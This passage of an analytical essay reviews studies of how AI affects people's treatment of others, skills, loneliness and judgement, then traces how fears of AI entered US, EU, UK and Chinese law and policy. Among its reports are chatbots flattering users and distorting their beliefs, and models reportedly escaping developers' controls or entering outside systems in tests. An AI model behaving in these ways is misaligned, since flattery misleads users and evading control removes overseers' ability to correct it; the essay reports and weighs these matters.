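In the first of five experiments, 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour. They then rated three ideas for cutting costs at work: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with wristbands. Support was low in both groups but slightly higher among those who had seen the robot dance, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.64 among those who had seen it do parkour.

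Two of the experiments tested the theory more closely. In one, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responds to emotions, an AI system that makes medical diagnoses, or a program that summarises survey answers. Only the therapist led them to rate people in general as colder and more mechanical, so a machine's intelligence wasn't enough to produce the effect. In the other, with 451 people, some participants read that the robot could also see X-rays and infrared light. In this group, those who had seen it dance rated people as more human, reversing the effect. Kim and McGill attribute this to such a robot being too unlike humans for people to put it in the same category. The reversal counts against the simpler explanation that impressive machines make humans look worthless by comparison.

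The last two experiments involved real money. In one, participants who had just read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses chose between an Amazon gift card and a Costco one. Of those who had also read that AI understands emotions well, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of those who had read that it understands them poorly. In the final experiment, people could give a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff. About 37% gave it after reading about an emotionally responsive virtual assistant, compared with 50% after reading about one that only summarised customers' details.

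Both choices have other possible explanations. An article praising AI may make a technology company more appealing, whatever readers think of its workers. People who learn that a virtual assistant copes with customers' emotions may conclude that the human staff have an easier job and need less support. The direct ratings of humanness avoid these problems but differed only slightly. Participants rated a human operator's humanness at 83.7 out of 100 after reading about the responsive assistant and 88.3 after reading about the other one.

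Kim and McGill registered all five studies in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected chance results. But several of the main results are barely statistically significant, and participants spent minutes watching a video or reading a text rather than months using a machine. None of them dealt with a real employee, so the headline of LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) slightly overstates what the experiments showed.

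Kim and McGill found the effect again in supplementary studies, but no independent team appears to have published a direct replication. Two other teams have tested related ideas.

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, asked people to spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half of the participants thought it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption supposedly written by someone else. In both studies, with 1,261 participants in total, those who knew they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower, by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. They had also been more demanding towards their partner, and Tey and colleagues think this carried over to how they treated the next person. Participants gave their ratings immediately after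 the task, so the effect might be short-lived.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) used a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Across two experiments, 4,171 people played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be a bot or a human, and then played with a real person. In the first experiment, playing with a supposed bot roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the real person afterwards. For example, if 60% would otherwise have cooperated, about 43% would do so after playing with a supposed bot.

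People who first played with a bot that returned cooperation for cooperation cooperated more with the next person than people whose bot had played at random. This held whether they thought their first partner was a bot or a human. A well-behaved machine might therefore improve how people treat each other, or at least do less damage. However, these bots followed simple rules and couldn't hold a conversation.

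The three teams found effects in the same direction but disagree about the cause, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Kim and McGill recommend stressing how machines differ from people. In the other two sets of experiments, people behaved worse after dealing with something they believed to be a machine, so reminding them of the difference could also do harm. Researchers would have to follow people for much longer to find out which influence is stronger in daily life. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a project with that aim.

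### Skills lost and skills never learned

A person who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may be out of the habit of concentrating. Only losing a skill is deskilling in the strict sense, and it is the hardest of the three to demonstrate.

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopies. It compares only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

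That is a fall of six percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be small or very large. In *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Reiss describes the same result as a drop of roughly 20% relative to the original rate.

The study's main weakness is that doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes that winter, such as a heavier workload, could have affected the result. The centres carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Doctors with more patients to examine may look less carefully. According to a media release on Scimex, a science news site, the researchers stress the limits of an observational study.

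Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to the AI's help and paid less attention when it was off. That would still be dangerous for patients, but a few weeks without AI might reverse it. Nobody tested the doctors again after such a break. Specialists also disagree about the general pattern. An editorial on another colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes its results as "a reassuring signal".

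Chatbots are easier to study with randomised experiments, because researchers can give them to some students and not others. Five such experiments cover learning and reasoning, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), Shen and Tamkin (2026), Liu and colleagues (2026), Barcaui (2025) and Kestin and colleagues (2025).

| Experiment | Participants and task | When they were tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
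| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils practising maths | Right after practice, without AI | 17% worse after using an ordinary chatbot; no clear loss with a tutoring version |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library | Right after the task, without AI | 50% on a quiz with AI help, 67% without it |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people doing tasks such as maths and reading | Right after about ten minutes of help, without AI | Worse answers, and more people gave up |
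| Barcaui | 120 undergraduates studying a new topic | 45 days later | 57.5% after studying with ChatGPT, 68.5% after studying without it |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard physics students | After each lesson | Students learned more with an AI tutor than in class |

The first three experiments show that AI help can make people do worse as soon as it is gone. In the clearest example, Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but did worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. They seem to have got the answers without learning the method. They hadn't lost any ability, but a pupil who practises like this all year will know less mathematics at the end of it.

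Barcaui's experiment is the only one of the five that tested students after a long delay. It suggests that the disadvantage can last for weeks, though some students missed the later test and it covered a single topic. It too measured what students had failed to learn or remember, not the loss of a skill they already had.

The exceptions in the table are both tutors. In the Turkish experiment, the tutoring version gave hints that teachers had helped to write, and it avoided giving the answer. At Harvard, the instructors designed the AI tutor to take students through each problem in steps. So the father is right to worry about a chatbot that does his children's homework, but a different chatbot could help them learn. That is only partly reassuring, because pupils can usually choose the one that does the work for them.

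*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) got far more publicity than any of these experiments. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. This isn't evidence of brain damage, since people also do less mental work when they add up figures on a calculator. The most interesting comparison, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, involved only 18 participants divided between two groups.

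To show lasting skill loss, researchers would have to give AI to half of a group of already skilled people for months, take it away, and test everyone both immediately and after some practice. None of the studies here did this, so they don't show the permanent, society-wide loss of skills that the enfeeblement argument depends on.

### Company and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of how chatbots affect loneliness. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, during which the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

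The version of the chatbot people received made no significant difference to their loneliness, how much they socialised or their dependence on the chatbot. An early draft from March 2025 did report some differences, and some of the press coverage relies on it. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, and most newspapers reported this result.

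Only the first of these findings comes from random assignment. The trial didn't assign heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more instead of the other way round. Measuring everyone's loneliness at the start only partly solves this problem. For example, a woman whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier in the fourth, though the chatbot caused neither. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for four weeks is better or worse for people than not using it.

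Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but with a sample that small, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

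Guingrich and Graziano also found a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those people reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. They call this possible "cause for concern". But they measured the size of the impact without recording whether it was good or bad, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their marriage would score the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed theirs. The pattern is also a correlation, because people can't be randomly assigned to want company.

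Kirk and colleagues (2025) reached a similar overall result in a larger trial. They gave 3,532 people AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Over a month, some participants became more attached to the AI, but the researchers found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. This would worry supporters of AI companions, because people apparently kept wanting something that did them little good.

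So far, ordinary adults who spend a few minutes a day with a chatbot don't become noticeably lonelier within a month. The fear is mostly about other people and longer periods, such as a fourteen-year-old who spends every evening with an AI companion, or someone who has used one since a divorce three years ago. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a lonely teenager to such use, so the evidence about these cases will probably remain correlational. Trials that compare individuals also can't detect the wider shortage of human company that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns to detect it.

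### Judgement and agency

Someone may keep her skills and her friends and still let a chatbot decide what she believes and does. Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in "Who's in Charge?", a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this study concerns individual users rather than economies and states. It counts a conversation as potentially disempowering if it risks doing one of three things:

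- **Distorting beliefs.** For example, a user suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her, and the chatbot confirms it.
- **Distorting value judgements.** A user asks whether his girlfriend is a bad person, and adopts the chatbot's verdict in place of his own.
- **Distorting actions.** A user sends his girlfriend a message that the chatbot wrote from start to finish, although it doesn't reflect what he cares about.

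Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgements in about one in 2,100, and for actions in about one in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in roughly one in 50 to one in 70. The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and they rose over time. Even at this low rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

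Users rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than other conversations. This pattern did not hold when users appeared to have acted on the chatbot's judgement or sent messages it had written, and some of them said they regretted doing so. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore unintentionally make this problem worse, and wouldn't see this in its customer satisfaction data.

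The biggest limitation is that Anthropic was studying its own product. Its researchers chose the definitions and one of its models classified the conversations, so outsiders can't easily check the rates. Companies normally have an incentive to report fewer problems, so the unwelcome findings about ratings and rising rates are more credible than the reassuring finding that problems are rare. The study also measured potential problems rather than confirmed ones, since a transcript can't show what the user believed beforehand or whether she asked friends before sending the message.

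Experiments give better evidence of cause, though on a narrower question. Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts with others, including conflicts from their own lives, with chatbots that either flattered them or didn't. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who were flattered became more certain they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, which fits the ratings Claude's users gave. The father worries that his children will prefer chatbots to friends, but a chatbot may also damage a friendship by agreeing with everything the children say about it.

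### Young workers and the missing unemployment

The strongest evidence that AI is replacing people at work concerns the youngest workers. The "Canaries" study, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of Americans. The August 2026 update found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, found a 13% gap.

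In September 2026, however, Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. One would expect such a spike if AI were taking young people's jobs on a large scale.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that a fifth of young workers would normally be in the most exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those jobs then affects about four in every hundred young workers. If three of those four take other work, such as a shop job instead of programming, or return to studying instead of looking for work, they don't count as unemployed. Unemployment then rises by about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

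The Canaries study is therefore better at detecting changes in particular jobs, while Wu's finding is better evidence of how much young people as a group have been harmed. The title of the August update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

It's less certain that AI caused the gap. Occupations weren't exposed to AI at random, and programming, one of the most exposed, was also hurt by higher interest rates and by technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic. The study compares workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all staff equally. It also found that older workers in the same occupations did much better. But companies that need to save money for any reason often start by not hiring beginners, so the age pattern fits other explanations too.

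Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. They linked official records to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, most of whom used chatbots, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2%. Their data end in 2024, before capable AI agents were common, and beginners could have lost earnings or hours even if the average worker did not.

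None of these figures describes the translator's situation. Payroll records leave her out if she is self-employed, and most surveys count her as employed even if she now corrects machine translations for half her old fee. Researchers would have to ask her whether she still feels needed.

### Fears that a trial can and can't settle

| Fear | Kind of support | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes people treat others as less human | Causal, for small effects measured within minutes (Kim and McGill, Tey and colleagues, Harrell and Traeger) | Whether the effects last or grow with daily use |
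| AI stops people learning | Causal, when it does the work for them | Years of use at school |
| AI destroys skills people already have | A before-and-after comparison (Budzyń and colleagues) | Whether the skill returns with practice |
| Chatbots make people lonely | Correlation with heavy use; trials found no significant overall effect (Fang and colleagues, Guingrich and Graziano) | Children, and use over years |
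| AI takes over people's judgement | Causal for flattery; otherwise counts of risky conversations | What users do afterwards |
| AI replaces workers | Correlation, concentrated among the young | How much of the gap AI caused |

The loan applicant's complaint isn't in the table because no trial could settle it. Even if people who got their decision from a program were just as content as those who spoke to a bank employee, she could still think the bank owed her a hearing.

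The other fears also involve value judgements. Researchers might one day show that people with AI companions see their friends half as often and are just as happy. The father would call that a loss, while someone who finds other people exhausting might call it progress. A trial can measure how much mental arithmetic or map-reading people give up, but someone still has to decide which skills are worth keeping. Doctors' ability to find an adenoma when the computer fails is clearly worth keeping, but it is harder to say how much is lost if few people can write a letter of condolence without help.

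## How fear entered law and policy

Politicians often justify AI laws by pointing to a danger that people fear. They may still have planned the law before the fear spread, or wanted it for another reason. Fear is more likely to have made a difference if:

- it spread before officials started work on the measure, and not just before they announced it;
- the people who made the decision gave it as their reason, though they may do this because it sounds good;
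- someone added words about the danger to later drafts;
- places where people were less afraid did not take the same steps, and places where people were just as afraid did.

General public worry about AI is a poor explanation for why some countries pass AI laws and others don't. In Pew's international survey, South Koreans were far less worried than Americans, yet South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024 and the US Congress has passed none. A worried public is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for such a law. Fear could still explain particular measures, especially if the policymakers responsible felt it themselves.

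### Three governments in 2023

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this as a sign that talk of catastrophe already influences policy. But the statement can't have caused the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, more than two years before the statement came out.

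Fears about AI may have influenced one part of the EU's AI Act. The final text of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and its preamble mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves. The 2021 proposal contained none of this. ChatGPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the rules on general-purpose models, because a law organised around particular uses had no good place for a model that people could use for almost anything. But it does not explain why lawmakers wrote about models copying themselves.

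Experts who feared catastrophe also helped to put the Act into practice. Bareis and colleagues report that Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, became chair of a working group on the Act's code of practice in October 2024. Companies that sign the finished code must assess risks that include loss of control.

The evidence that these fears influenced policy is stronger in Britain. The government's white paper on AI, published in March 2023, was mainly about encouraging innovation and gave existential risk very little space. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the extinction statement followed six days later. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. In October he quoted the statement in a speech, told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said Britain would found an AI Safety Institute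 to test new models.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The timing, Sunak's words and the change since the white paper suggest that fear of catastrophe mattered. But the British public wasn't unusually frightened. In a later Politico poll on the risk that AI would destroy humanity, French and German respondents gave similar answers to British ones, and neither of their governments had called a summit about it. Sunak's conversations with a few experts and executives explain Britain's decision to hold the summit better than public opinion does.

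The institute still exists, but the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it wouldn't deal with bias or freedom of speech. It tests models by agreement with the companies, and no British law requires them to take part.

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about. This is an example of fiction reaching a decision-maker, but it is weak evidence that the film changed the order, since his staff had been working on AI for months.

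### California's veto and three state laws

California's SB 1047 was the first American bill focused on catastrophic risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft the bill, which would have created an oversight board, required safety tests, and made companies liable for some disasters. Bareis and colleagues quote its aim of reducing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and report critics' complaint that such bills distract lawmakers from present problems.

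Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and could give people a false sense of security. AI companies and investors had also lobbied hard against it.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the liability rules that had caused much of the dispute. The fear of losing control did make it into the law, whose definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

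New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) lost its strongest parts in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would remove this ban and lower the fines. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

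New York has at least prepared to enforce its RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a registration website is already running and that the state's financial regulator will carry out the law through a new office. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a separate team to enforce AI laws, but was still hiring lawyers for it. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the team as apparently the first of its kind in any state.

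Illinois went slightly further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause very large property damage. (WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) puts the damage at $1 million, probably an error for $1 billion, the figure in California's law.) They must also pay for an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. The audits, safety plans and incident reports start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begins a year earlier.

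Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, said the harms weren't theoretical, and mentioned an attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired. WTOP reports that he also alluded to Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking ability. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said Illinois wouldn't wait for Congress.

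The break-in at Hugging Face began five days after Pritzker signed, so none of the three state laws can be a response to it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) shows that Illinois used California's law as a model, and that all three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden's order had used the same number. Experts and officials worked out much of this approach in 2023 and 2024, which gave state legislators a text to adapt.

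### Washington after 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That October, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators.

Americans' views changed much less than federal policy did. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race fell between late 2023 and late 2024, but by April 2026 it was back to its 2023 level. Federal policy had reversed because a different party held the White House. Comparing the two administrations is more informative than comparing countries, because the voters and the constitution were the same.

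It also casts doubt on Bareis and colleagues' suggestion that the alliance between Musk and Trump, and Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Musk has warned about extinction, but Vance dismissed such worries in Paris, and Andreessen has helped fund a campaign for lighter regulation. We can't infer what a politician will do about superintelligence from their ties to people who talk about it.

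Trump then tried to stop states from regulating AI as well. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Six months later, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and by the end of November none of the administration's other attempts to block these laws had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

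By the summer of 2026 the administration was less relaxed about the most powerful models. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine them before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) thinks he was reacting to their ability to attack computer systems. On 29 September he and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of protection:

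1. Controls that monitor models during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's wording suggests that security fears were behind it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the controls are meant to track models' behaviour in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that in tests over the previous months. The summary contains nothing about extinction or lost jobs. Campaigners had spent years trying to make "super intelligence" sound dangerous, but a separate order required officials to use it instead of "artificial intelligence",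 on the grounds that it captures the technology's "promise".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. The accord may have been partly a way to avoid a law, since he had just praised "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering giving it legal force, but had not done so by early December. Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by then.

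### A ban on superintelligence and talks with China

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, reflects the fear of extinction more closely than any other American proposal. Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity" in the press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

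Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) noted that he hadn't yet released the full text. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a second launch on 23 September, with the support of several people working at AI companies. The first announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so his warning can't have prompted the bill, though it may have helped it win support.

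Incidents better explain the bill's timing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models that had escaped controls or entered outside systems without permission. But Sanders had called for a pause before these incidents became public, so they probably strengthened a view he already held. Congress hasn't passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

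Fear of losing control has also entered diplomacy, though so far it has produced only talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was supposed to meet by November. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the dialogue's aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents.

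On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's government said that AI should remain "under human control". Biden and Xi had agreed two years earlier that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments can fear losing control of AI and still want to build it first, and Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

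### Laws against dehumanisation

Legal limits on automated decisions about people long predate ChatGPT. In 1978, France prohibited decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour if they were based only on automatic processing. In 1995, the EU told its member states to provide similar protection, which it kept in the data protection regulation that has applied since 2018. Someone who is refused a loan by a program can usually give her side, challenge the result and ask for a person to review the case. These rules concern dehumanisation as a way of treating people.

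The EU AI Act continues that tradition. It prohibits AI that manipulates or deceives people into decisions that cause them significant harm, and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. It also prohibits social scoring and, with a few exceptions, the use of AI to read people's emotions at work or school. According to the preamble, such practices violate human dignity. The bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them face the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

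The 2021 proposal already included a narrower ban on manipulation, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. Negotiators later widened it to cover deception as well as subliminal techniques. The recent fear of chatbots may have encouraged this change, but Europe's older concern with dignity and data protection explains the original ban.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is easier to trace to particular events. Senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, a few months after a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She campaigned for the bill. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death, and Newsom signed the bill in October. Operators must tell people that they are talking to AI if they might mistake it for a person, have a plan for conversations about suicide, and remind children every three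 hours to take a break.

This only partly addresses the father's fear. A boy could take every break, never think of harming himself, and still stop seeing his friends. Lawmakers found it much easier to agree on rules about suicide than about loneliness, for which there is no obvious limit to set. A newer New York law comes closer. From June 2027, according to The Paypers, it will restrict chatbots for minors that give emotionally manipulative or flattering responses, or deceive users by acting human.

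China has gone further. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft told companies not to make replacing people's social lives a design goal, and to remind users to take a break after two hours. These provisions are close to the father's worry. As the deadline approached, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents.

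Public fear is unlikely to explain China's rules on AI companions. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though Ipsos reaches mostly urban, better-off people in China. The government also has its own reasons to control what AI companions say to the millions of people who trust them. Its rules may both protect children and increase its power.

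There are fewer laws on replacing workers with AI than the poll results would suggest. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on automated decisions at work that the state's unions had backed. In September 2026, the state adopted a narrower law that bans employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The law deals mainly with how employers treat workers, so an employer can still replace a translator with a machine if a human makes the decision.

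Laws of this kind can also become weaker. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from unfair automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast reports that the privacy group EPIC objected to the loss of many testing and safety requirements.

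### How the two groups of measures compare

| Measure | Legal force in early December 2026 | Speed | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Tests by agreement | Announced five months after the extinction statement | Prime minister, with advice from AI experts |
| California SB 1047 | None: vetoed | Seven months from bill to veto | Wiener, Center for AI Safety |
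| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | 22 months from bill to effect | State legislators |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; most duties from 2028 | At least 18 months from signature to audits | State legislators, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack | President and six companies |
| Superintelligence ban | None: not passed | Pending since September | Sanders and Casar |
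| US–China dialogue | None: talks | Agreed in September, on the agenda in November | The two presidents |
| **Dehumanisation** | | | |
| EU ban on manipulation | Binding since February 2025 | 46 months from proposal to effect | European Commission |
| California SB 243 | Binding since January 2026 | 11 months from bill to effect | Padilla, bereaved parents |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | Binding since July 2026 | Seven months from draft to effect | Internet regulator |
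| California limit on AI firing | Enacted September 2026 | 21 months from the first, vetoed bill | State legislators; unions backed the first bill |

The measures against dehumanisation generally have more legal force, partly because they require less of companies. Showing a reminder every three hours costs a company almost nothing, whereas pausing development could cost it billions. Compliance is also easier to check. An inspector can see whether a chatbot tells children that it isn't human, but there is no agreed test for whether a future model will escape control.

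The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the list includes summits and failed bills about catastrophe but omits the many failed bills about chatbots. For example, on the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. Neither group is consistently faster. Governments announced institutes and accords within months, while laws about either fear took between seven months and almost four years.

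### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Most evidence about what policymakers fear comes from speeches, in which they are trying to persuade someone. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked them directly in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. In spring 2022, they surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, they put the same questions to another 504.

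| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

These changes are too large to be chance, and the mix of parties doesn't explain them, since the second sample contained slightly more Republicans. Officials became more pessimistic and more willing to regulate at the same time, as we would expect if fear increases support for regulation, but the survey can't show that one caused the other. Hatz and colleagues questioned different people each year, so they couldn't check whether the officials who became more worried also changed their minds about regulation.

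They also caution that other things happened between the two surveys. The second took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the letter calling for a pause and around the time of the extinction statement. The officials may have reacted to ChatGPT, to warnings about it, or to both.

The survey had no question about extinction. Across both years, 83% of the officials who were asked expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 56% thought it would make a war between great powers more likely. The most popular policies were stricter data privacy (80%) and retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs (76%). These officials mostly had ordinary political worries and would probably have found a bill about chatbots or privacy easier to defend to voters than one about superintelligence.

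Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about AI's effects but disagreed more about what government should do. A Republican who becomes more afraid of AI may therefore still vote against regulating it. Most of the officials also thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI soon, so they could support regulation in a survey without expecting to have to write it.

### Public opinion, experts or incidents?

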